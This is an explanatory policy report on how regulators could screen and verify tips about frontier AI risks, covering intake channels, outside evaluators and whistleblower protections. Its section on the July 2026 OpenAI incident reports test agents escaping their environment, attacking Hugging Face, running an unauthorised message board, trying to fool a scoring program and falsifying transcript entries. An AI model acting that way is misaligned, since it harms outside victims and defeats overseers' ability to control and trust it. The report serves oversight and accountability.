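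So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect and a 64% chance of finding no significant difference. If AI had no effect, the trial would have found no significant difference at least 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for that result is therefore about 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67. A screener who thought it 50% likely that AI doubled the odds should lower that to about 40%. The result leaned slightly against AI, which justifies a somewhat larger reduction, but a trial that found no significant difference is still a poor reason to close a report.

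The 1.42 doesn't prove danger either. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Better users, or people who already knew some biology and could spot wrong answers, might have gained more. The trial is strong evidence that test scores alone can't establish how much a model helps in practice. But the models it tested are now old, so it is weak evidence about a model that a company finished last month.

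The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. A regulator with a month to decide on a release could not commission such a trial in response to a tip.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was easy to establish because Hugging Face had its own evidence, having logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. Its staff tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they ran a model on their own computers. A regulator's specialists would need similar tools.

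OpenAI's staff did not know at first that their agents were responsible for the attack. They found out after an internal investigation, when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If an employee had reported the attack before then, the company might have sincerely denied it.

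Understanding what the agents had done, and why, took more work. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate seven questions. They planned two days on site but needed six. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at length. The investigators could not read everything, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, which used about $400,000 of free credits. If a regulator had to pay that much to check a report with a 10% chance of being true, the check would be worth its cost only if confirming the report could avert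 a loss of more than $4 million.

The investigators also had to check whether the evidence was complete. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not use them to judge how typical the intruders were. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

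From this they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' recorded reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it.

Several doubts remained. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the team found involved small, obvious experiments, but the team could not rule out subtler falsifications. They also could not query the internal model, and they had to trust an analysis tool that was itself one of the two models involved. The tool made errors that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them.

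The team did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, all of which were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, gave more background, including several warning signs the company had missed in earlier weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

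According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including finding which part of a model's training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Six days on site could be enough for three skilled people to establish much of what happened, if the developer cooperates. A regulator that met resistance when it asked for transcripts would probably need longer than that to get the first file.

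### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risk.

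Redactions can still make a claim much harder to check. In its separate assessment of research speed, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too.

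OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the terms of that study. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look at OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

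Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and no standards for such work exist yet. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

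These arrangements would be of limited help to a regulator checking a tip. If an OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, so she can't safely bring them a concern she wants to keep from her employer. None of the four groups' assignments, as OpenAI has described them, is about weapons. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish.

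### A report that a company reclassified a result

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous engineer tells a regulator that her company's new model exceeded an internal threshold for help with biological weapons, and that someone then reclassified the result as below the threshold. She attaches no supporting evidence.

She is making two claims, that the company altered a result and that the model has a dangerous ability. The screener should begin with the alleged alteration, since records can settle it. He could send her ten questions in writing:

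1. Which version of which model did the team test, when, and is anyone using it now?
2. What is the threshold, and which document defines it?
3. Did you run the test, read the output, or hear about it from someone else?
4. What was the first score, and how many questions and attempts did it cover?
5. What changed afterwards: the score, the set of questions, the threshold or only the label?
6. Who made the change, when, and what reason did they give?
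7. Did a rule allowing the change exist before the first score came in?
8. What innocent explanations have you considered, and why do you reject them?
9. What has the company told the public, a regulator or its own board about the result?
10. Where are the records, who can see them, and when might the system delete them?

She can answer all of these without describing anything the model produced. A regulator does not need instructions for making a weapon to find out whether someone changed a score, and it should tell her not to send any.

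The screener would usually be able to spot noise at this stage. The sender might be unable to name a model or a date, or might only repeat press reports. An engineer who fears being identified may also leave questions blank, so the screener should check whether the remaining answers contain anything an outsider could not know.

She replies that the test had 100 questions and that the policy requires extra safeguards at 60%. She ran the test herself, and the model got 64 right. Nine days later the results page showed "56%, below threshold", and a colleague told her that some questions "didn't count".

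Before asking for an explanation, the regulator should have the company preserve these records:

- the model's answer to every question on every attempt, with the prompts, tools and settings;
- the exact version of the model, the scoring program and the answer key;
- every version of the threshold policy and of any rule for excluding questions, with dates;
- the log of who changed the results page;
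- messages, meeting notes and draft reports about the test.

A request that named this one test could identify the tipster if only four people had seen the first score. Asking for the records of all weapons-related tests over six months would protect her better, though the company would have to keep more records. The model's answers can stay on the company's premises, where a specialist with the right clearance can read them. The regulator can record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

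Suppose the records show that the team removed 20 questions, of which the model had answered 19 correctly. That left 45 correct answers out of 80, or 56%. The team might have found those 20 questions in the training data, in which case removing them was proper and the engineer made an honest mistake. Or someone might have gone through the model's correct answers looking for reasons to discard them. The scores before and after would be the same either way, so confirming the change doesn't show which explanation is right.

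| What to examine | If the change was improper | If it was a proper correction |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for excluding questions | Someone wrote it after the first score, or nobody wrote it down | It was in force before the test |
| The 20 questions | A specialist who cannot see the scores would keep most of them | The specialist would remove nearly the same 20 |
| Earlier models | The team left similar questions in when the score was low | The team removed such questions whatever the score |
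| Messages | Staff discuss how to get below 60% | Staff discuss where the questions had appeared |

To continue with invented figures, suppose the screener thinks there is a 25% chance that the change was improper. The screener then learns that the team wrote the exclusion rule after the first score, which is four times as likely if the change was improper as if it was proper. That raises the estimate to 57%. A specialist who cannot see the scores then finds good reason to remove only 6 of the 20 questions. If that finding is five times as likely after an improper change, even given the late rule, the estimate rises to 87%.

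With cooperation, two or three people could do this in a week or two, but they would still not know whether the model had the ability. A score of 56% on 80 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a score of 64% on 100 questions has a margin of about 9, so both ranges include the 60% threshold. To reduce the margin to 4 points, testers would need around 550 questions that the model had never seen, which specialists could take months to write. Even then, a high score would not show that a novice could follow the model's advice.

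The regulator does not have to wait for that. If it finds that the company altered the result improperly, it can ask the company to keep in place the safeguards that the 64% result would have triggered until someone repeats the test under a rule set in advance.

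## Designing the intake for reports about AI

Since late 2025, the European Union, California and New York have each opened a channel that might take a report from the engineer who saw her company's test score fall from 64% to 56%. The channels differ in who may submit a report, whether the agency can reply, and whether anyone has to read the report.

### The EU's three tools

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists these people as employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. Each gets a secure inbox where, according to the European Commission, they can follow the report's progress and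 answer the Office's questions while remaining anonymous.

The AI Office has also set itself deadlines for responding to tipsters, while the SEC promises nothing comparable. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the sender within fourteen whether it is the competent authority, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Three staff members receive all reports sent to the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders find lawyers. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so its praise of the channel is not independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice. If the three staff members did nothing else, they would have 27 hours for each report at 200 reports a year, and 22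 minutes at 15,000.

The AI Office invites reports of breaches of the AI Act and of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An engineer can therefore report a dangerous capability without first working out which law, if any, the company has broken.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, but they keep the protection if it turns out to be wrong. AIWI notes that the directive covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract can still use the reporting tool, but would have to rely on its confidentiality.

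Individuals and organisations without a professional connection can use a separate complaint tool, which is not anonymous. The sender must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement. The AI Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the sender agrees. But the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including testing the most advanced ones for systemic risks.

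The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a third channel, which does accept complaints about those articles. Only downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, can use it. They must show that they qualify, give reasons, and email a signed form.

Suppose an independent researcher with an ordinary subscription finds that a general-purpose model gives good advice on making a nerve agent. She has no professional connection to the provider and builds no product on its model, and the complaint tool doesn't cover the articles that the provider may have broken. None of the three tools clearly applies to her, so she would have to approach the AI Office some other way.

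### California's portal and its protected employees

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and members of the public. They submit reports through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential. The sender must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

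A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines these incidents narrowly, and an altered test score does not count as one. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's files, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test meant to provoke such deception.

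Under the section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. That discretion saves the office from reading every complaint about a chatbot. But victims are members of the public, and they may know about an incident before the developer does. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. If Hugging Face had used the portal on the first day, Cal OES would not have had to review its report.

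Employees have a different route. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

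The engineer may well qualify as a covered employee, because the term covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she may have a breach to report if her company published the 56% score to reassure people. But the law's whistleblower provisions don't name Cal OES as a recipient, so if she used the public portal, she might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The portal should display a warning about this before employees type anything.

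Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal process that lets these employees report anonymously. The company has to update the employee who reported every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

The public-records exemption covers incident reports, employees' reports and the risk summaries that large developers send to Cal OES, so a competitor cannot obtain them with a freedom-of-information request. The Attorney General or Cal OES may still send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, so people the reporter did not choose may read them.

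### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a portal for it on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items as California and allows the same discretion to leave public reports unreviewed.

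New York's deadline for developers is much shorter, at 72 hours. It starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one did, so a company can't delay its report until an internal investigation ends. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies, and a developer that gives that warning must still file the 72-hour report.

None of the sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers employees who report. Employees can still report through the Attorney General's portal, which Mondaq described in its article on her appeal to AI whistleblowers. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

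By late 2026, Congress had passed none of the several proposals before it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report dangers or violations, but would not offer awards. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

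The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents to the federal government and submit to independent verification. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original bill would have replaced the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, is now revising it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would set up a voluntary incident-reporting system. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

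| Channel | Who may write | Anonymity | What the authority owes the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes, with an inbox for questions | Receipt in 7 working days, decision on competence in 14, feedback in 3 to 6 months |
| EU complaint tool | Anyone, but not about Articles 53–55 | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit |
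| EU downstream channel | Companies building on another firm's model | No | The same |
| California, Cal OES | Developers and the public | Confidential; the law doesn't mention anonymity | Nothing in the law; review of public reports is optional |
| California, Attorney General | Employees responsible for incident risk | The law doesn't mention it | Nothing in the law |
| New York, DIGIT | Developers and the public | The law doesn't mention it | Nothing in the law; review of public reports is optional |

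Neither the European Commission's pages on its three tools nor Cal OES's page on its portal gives the number of reports received or any outcomes, so it is impossible to tell how well these channels work. California will probably publish the first figures. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one of employees' reports. New York's summaries start a year later. But California's laws require only information about reports that officials have reviewed, and New York's law has the same limit for incidents. If Cal OES received 500 public reports and read 20, the summary could describe the 20 and omit the rest. Publishing the number received as well would take almost no extra work.

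### Separate doors, and proof of a job without a name

A separate queue for insiders keeps their reports from getting lost among the public's, as happened in the small specialist channel described earlier. But some people, such as independent researchers, fit neither queue, and others pick the wrong one. Staff should move misplaced reports themselves, because a nervous sender who has to start again may give up.

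Anyone can also claim to be an insider. An agency could check by asking for a message from a work email address, but the employer may monitor that account, and there are safer methods.

A lawyer can vouch for the sender, and the SEC already requires anonymous whistleblowers to file through one. The lawyer could check a contract and a payslip and tell the agency only that the client works on model testing. This takes time and may cost money, though AIWI offers to connect insiders with lawyers who work for free.

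The agency can also test whether an anonymous sender has inside knowledge. Large developers have to send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and from January they will have to send them to DIGIT too. A screener with access to the latest summary could ask the sender about something in it that the company has never published, such as which team ran a certain test. The question must not give away the answer or anything else confidential. In California, the Attorney General receives employees' reports but Cal OES holds the summaries, so the Attorney General would need help from Cal OES.

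Cryptography might also spare an employee from having to trust the agency with her name. Many companies' mail servers attach a digital signature to each message. In principle, she could use software to prove that she holds a signed message addressed to someone at the company, without revealing the message or the address. This is called a zero-knowledge proof. She would have to install and use the software correctly, preferably on a computer that her employer does not own.

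All of these methods prove only that someone works at the company. The engineer who builds its website would pass, and an honest tester might be too afraid to try. The check should be optional, and passing it should only move a report up the queue.

### What she saw and what she concluded

Most people combine what they saw and what they think it means in one sentence. The engineer might write that "management hid a failed weapons test". She saw a score of 64% and, nine days later, a results page showing 56%. A colleague told her that some questions "didn't count". She inferred that someone had cheated.

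A form can have separate boxes for what the reporter saw, what they concluded and what others told them. The screener can then keep the observation even if the inference turns out to be wrong, and can see when an explanation came from a colleague who may know more. Separate boxes also help the screener weigh reports that agree, because five people who enter the same thing under "what others told me" may have a single source. The drawback is a longer form that some people will fill in badly, since people who feel certain of a conclusion tend to remember it as something they saw. Staff should read the boxes together and not reject a report because a sentence is in the wrong one.

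The best test of competence that fits on a form is to ask what would prove the reporter wrong. The engineer could answer that a rule for excluding contaminated questions, dated before the test, would settle her doubts. Her answer would show that she understands the alternative explanation, and the agency would learn which document to request first. Someone who has sincerely misjudged the facts may also realise it while answering and decide not to file a report.

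The answer can also show that no evidence would change the reporter's mind. Lemoine, for instance, had an explanation ready when LaMDA denied being a person. Asking the model again cannot help if the reporter counts only its confirming answers as evidence.

Asking reporters how they might be wrong can also discourage sound reports, because careful people can nearly always think of a way and may talk themselves out of sending one. A confident fraud will have an answer ready. The form should therefore include a note that doubts will not count against anyone, and screeners should treat a blank answer as missing information.

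### Writing back to someone with no name

A two-way anonymous channel can be simple. When the engineer submits her report, the system gives her a random case number and a passphrase. She returns a few days later from her own computer, enters both, and finds the agency's questions. She needs no email account, and the agency doesn't have to record where she connected from.

The main benefit is that a vague report, such as the earlier message about bosses faking the accounts, can be clarified. A reply can also correct anything the agency misread.

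Some senders will lose the passphrase or never come back. The agency should wait a set time, perhaps a month, before closing their reports for lack of an answer. It also cannot easily protect an unknown person from retaliation, so the engineer may eventually have to give her name to somebody, most likely a lawyer.

The agency's questions can also reveal what it already knows. A manager who suspected an investigation could pose as an anonymous employee and send in a mild complaint to see what the agency asked. Staff should ask only about what the sender has raised and never mention other reports.

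### How much detail to demand

Noise and speculation rarely contain checkable details, so requiring such details on the intake form filters out much of both. But these details can identify the person who supplies them, even when the form has no field for a name.

Suppose 40 people at a company work on biological tests, 10 of them joined this year, and two of those 10 work in the London office. A report that reveals all three facts about its writer narrows the possible sources to two people, though none of the facts seems dangerous alone. The agency probably needs to know only that the writer works on biological tests, so its form shouldn't ask when they joined or where they work.

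The company could learn who made the report if somebody stole or leaked the agency's file, which encryption and a small staff make less likely. If the agency acts on the report, the company could also work backwards from the questions it receives. Four people saw the 64% score, and the company would first suspect any of them who had objected in a meeting. According to AIWI, the AI Office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with others. To protect whistleblowers well, that rule has to cover facts that only a few people know, as well as names.

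The burden of a form that demands many details falls mostly on honest people. Someone inventing a report can supply as many details as the form requires without risk, and a chatbot will write them. A real insider's details are accurate, so each one makes it easier for the company to identify her. A demanding form therefore screens out idle speculation fairly well, but it is bad at stopping deliberate fabrication and deters the people the channel most needs.

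These invented figures show how an agency could get this wrong without noticing. Suppose 200 people a year would fill in a short form, and 4 of their reports would be true and serious. A long form with every field compulsory would cut the other reports from 196 to 60, but it would also deter 2 of the 4 insiders with true and serious reports. Reading a short form takes half an hour, and examining a detailed account takes four hours.

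| Design | Reports received | True ones with enough detail to check | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form, no follow-up | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| Long form, everything compulsory | 62 | 2 | 248 |
| Short form, then questions to 60 senders | 200 | 3 | 340 |

A manager comparing the two forms would see that the share of true reports rose from 2% to 3.2% with the long one, and might call it a success. But the statistics would not include the two insiders who closed the page.

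The staged design takes 92 more hours than the long form and yields one more true report. At $100 an hour, the extra time costs $9,200, which is worth spending if the extra report averts a larger loss. This comparison assumes that three of the four insiders will reveal in a conversation what only two would put on a form. That seems plausible because, by the time of the conversation, they know that somebody has read and understood their report and has a reason for asking. They can also refuse one question and still answer the others. But no agency appears to have measured the difference for AI reports.

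The four items that California and New York require are at the other extreme. They suit a developer reporting its own incident, since nobody needs to ask how the company knows. If a stranger provided only those items, the report would leave out how the person knows, what they inferred, and where the records are, and neither law requires the agency to have a way to ask. The two portals may ask for more than the laws require, but if they don't, they resemble the first row of the table.

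### Dangerous files and company secrets

The engineer may want to attach the model's answers to prove her point. If her claim is about weapons, the form should display an instruction not to attach them, and this should appear before the upload button does. The form should instead ask for the name of the file containing the answers, where it is stored and who can open it. The drawback is that the screener has to judge the report without seeing its best evidence.

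Trade secrets need less caution, because a leaked training method mainly costs the company money. The agency can accept documents containing them if the software encrypts the files on the sender's computer, only a few named staff hold the keys, and the system records who opens each file. The EU's whistleblower tool uses certified encryption, and the AI Office restricts internal access to reports, according to Pingen. Downstream providers send their complaints by email, although these might also include confidential documents about someone else's model.

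Under SB 53, developers may not prevent covered employees from "disclosing" information with good cause, but the law does not mention copying files. An engineer who downloads a folder might have less protection than one who describes its contents. The intake form should explain this plainly and refer reporters to a lawyer.

She can also send proof that a file exists without sending the file. If she calculates the digital fingerprint of the original results page and submits only that short code, the agency logs when it arrives. If the company later produces a file with the same fingerprint, the agency knows that this exact version existed by that date. A mismatch proves much less, because saving the same page again can change the code. Calculating a fingerprint on a work computer may also leave a trace.

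### Securing records before the company hears of the report

Companies delete logs routinely, and a few may delete them on purpose. An agency that orders a company to preserve records also tells it that somebody has complained. Even if the order comes quickly and covers many tests, the company will take some hours after receiving it to stop deleting logs.

A standing rule that every large developer keep the raw results of its weapons and cybersecurity tests for two years would avoid this, because the agency would not have to send a warning first. It could take its time over a report, and its request for records could look like a routine inspection. SB 53 has a narrower rule, under which a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. That would not cover the engineer's test logs unless they were part of the document.

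The drawback is that companies would have to store a lot of material, some of it hazardous, mostly for tests that nobody ever questions. Two years is a guess at the right balance, but the period should at least exceed the time a report may wait to be read plus the six months the AI Office has to give feedback.

Other organisations may hold copies of the evidence. An outside evaluator may have the first score, and a victim like Hugging Face has its own logs. The agency can contact them before it contacts the developer, if it trusts them to keep the matter confidential. Evaluators who work inside a company may have to tell that company, as Apollo Research must at OpenAI when an employee who is not on its approved list comes forward.

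### A lane for the same day

None of the three jurisdictions has published a deadline for reading an urgent report from an employee or a member of the public. The 24-hour rules in California and New York apply to developers. The AI Office gives itself fourteen working days to decide whether a report is within its powers.

The form's first question could be whether somebody might be killed or seriously hurt in the next few days. A "yes" would put the report in an urgent lane, display the emergency services number, and alert a duty officer, who would read the report within hours and decide whether it stays in that lane. The officer would also need someone to call. This is easier in New York, where large developers have to name three contacts in the disclosure statements they file with DIGIT.

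The same-day lane only works if few reports use it, for the reasons in the earlier queueing example. Many people who write about AI sincerely believe that it threatens everyone, so the form should ask what will happen, where and by when. "The company will publish the model's files on Thursday, and the filter for weapons questions does not work" belongs in the lane because nobody can recall the files afterwards, but "Superintelligence will kill us all" does not, even if it is true.

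Acting quickly also increases the risk to the reporter. If a report describes a meeting that ended at noon and the duty officer calls the company two hours after receiving it, the company will have few people to suspect. The agency may not have time to ask the reporter's permission before calling, so the form has to let reporters state in advance what the agency may do if it cannot reach them.

### Closing a report and looking at it again

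Closing a report with a reason from a short list is more useful than closing it with "no further action". The list might include *outside our powers*, *too vague and no reply*, *duplicate*, *reporter not in a position to know*, *innocent explanation confirmed*, and *no available test can settle this*. The screener would add a sentence on what new evidence would reopen the report. At five minutes each, recording this for the 187 reports closed on the small channel would take about 16 hours a year. An auditor could then find every report closed for lack of expertise, and a later reader could tell a cleared company from one that nobody checked. The SEC's New York staff failed to make that distinction with Madoff.

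The agency can usually tell the reporter the category safely, so that she knows whether more information would help. The full reason may contain the company's secrets, or may show a manager posing as an employee how far the agency has got. Screeners may also write more blandly if they expect the reporter to read their reasons, so the agency needs a separate version for its file.

Someone who thinks the screener misunderstood their report should be able to ask for a second review. A different reader, preferably from another profession, would read the report without first seeing the original decision. If a third of the senders of those 187 closed reports asked for a second review, and each review took three hours, the reviews would add about 190 hours of work a year.

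The agency can infer little about who is right from a request to reconsider a closed report, because people with an obsession ask as readily as people with evidence. Without a limit, two senders like the SEC's most prolific pair could double their impact by appealing every closure. Allowing one request per report, and requiring it to add a fact or point to a specific error, would keep most of the benefit. An anonymous reporter can use this right only if the inbox stays open after closure, so the agency should keep it open for at least a few months.

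### A form of twelve questions

Only questions 1, 2 and 4 need to be compulsory in this sketch. The rest can wait for the inbox if the sender prefers.

| Question | What the answer distinguishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Could anyone be killed or seriously hurt in the next few days? How? | The same-day lane from the ordinary queue |
| 2. Which company, and which model or system? | An actionable report from one too vague to follow |
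| 3. How are you connected to the company? You may offer proof without your name. | Insiders from the public, and close knowledge from distant |
| 4. What did you see, hear or do yourself, and roughly when? | First-hand knowledge from rumour |
| 5. What did others tell you, and how do they know? | Independent reports from repetitions of one source |
| 6. What do you conclude from this? | Claims about a company's conduct from claims about a model's ability |
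| 7. What innocent explanation have you considered, and what would prove you wrong? | A sound report from a sincere misjudgment |
| 8. Has the company told the public or an authority anything different? | A possible breach of the law from a worrying but lawful result |
| 9. What records exist, where are they, and when might they disappear? Do not attach dangerous material. | Claims that records can settle from those that need new tests; urgent preservation from routine |
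| 10. About how many people know each of the main facts? | Facts the agency can use openly from those that would expose you |
| 11. Whom else have you told, and when? | A new report from a duplicate; a company already on notice from one that is not |
| 12. What may we do with this, and what if we cannot reach you? | Permission to approach the company or another agency from a request for advice only |

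Question 4 asks for a rough date because an exact one might match a single meeting or login. For question 10, "under five", "five to fifty" and "more than fifty" would be precise enough.

An agency can test such a form by randomly giving half its visitors the short version and half the long one, then counting how many finish each, without storing anything else about them. If 50% finished the short form and 35% the long one, about 170 visitors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The count would not show how many of those who gave up had something true to report. For that, the agency could ask insiders it already knows, such as people who have left AI companies and spoken publicly, to fill in both versions about an invented case and mark the question at which they would have stopped.

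## Staffing a unit that can judge AI reports

The twelve questions help only if the first reader understands the answers. In US aviation, former pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have long read the reports of hazards and near misses that pilots, controllers and cabin crew send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The space agency NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which funds it.

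### Pilots' reports, read by pilots

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the company had no way to warn other airlines.

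ASRS opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, put the year's intake at about 126,000 reports, 85% of which would come through airlines that forward their own staff's reports.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how much more work it needs. They combine reports of the same event into one record. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the person who filed the report. The analyst then removes everything that could identify that person and returns the part of the form with their name on it as proof of filing. Any call has to come before NASA destroys the original report.

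When a report describes a hazard, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation that can act on it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X so that pilots in bad weather would not mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

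NASA's recent documents don't include the number of analysts. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that there were about ten, all part-time, and that they fully processed only 20% of reports. There are probably more analysts now. According to the program briefing, they have over 600 years of experience combined, and Hooey says the senior ones have over 30 years each, which suggests about twenty people.

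They can't spend long on each report. The contract to process the reports costs about $3 million a year, including $2.84 million for labour. At an assumed $100 an hour with overheads, the labour budget buys 28,400 hours, or 13.5 minutes per report for reading, calls, alerts and management together. The SEC's first readers had about as long for each tip. A retired captain can do a lot in a few minutes with a report of a confusing runway sign, because she has probably seen one like it.

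### What ASRS gains and loses by staying out of enforcement

The FAA may not use an ASRS report in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. This gives pilots a good reason to describe mistakes that nobody else noticed. NASA also keeps no names, so an employer can obtain little from it.

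The same arrangement leaves ASRS unable to deal with misconduct. Hooey says it is neither a whistleblowing nor an enforcement system. It can't order anyone to fix anything, and once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can ask the writer another question.

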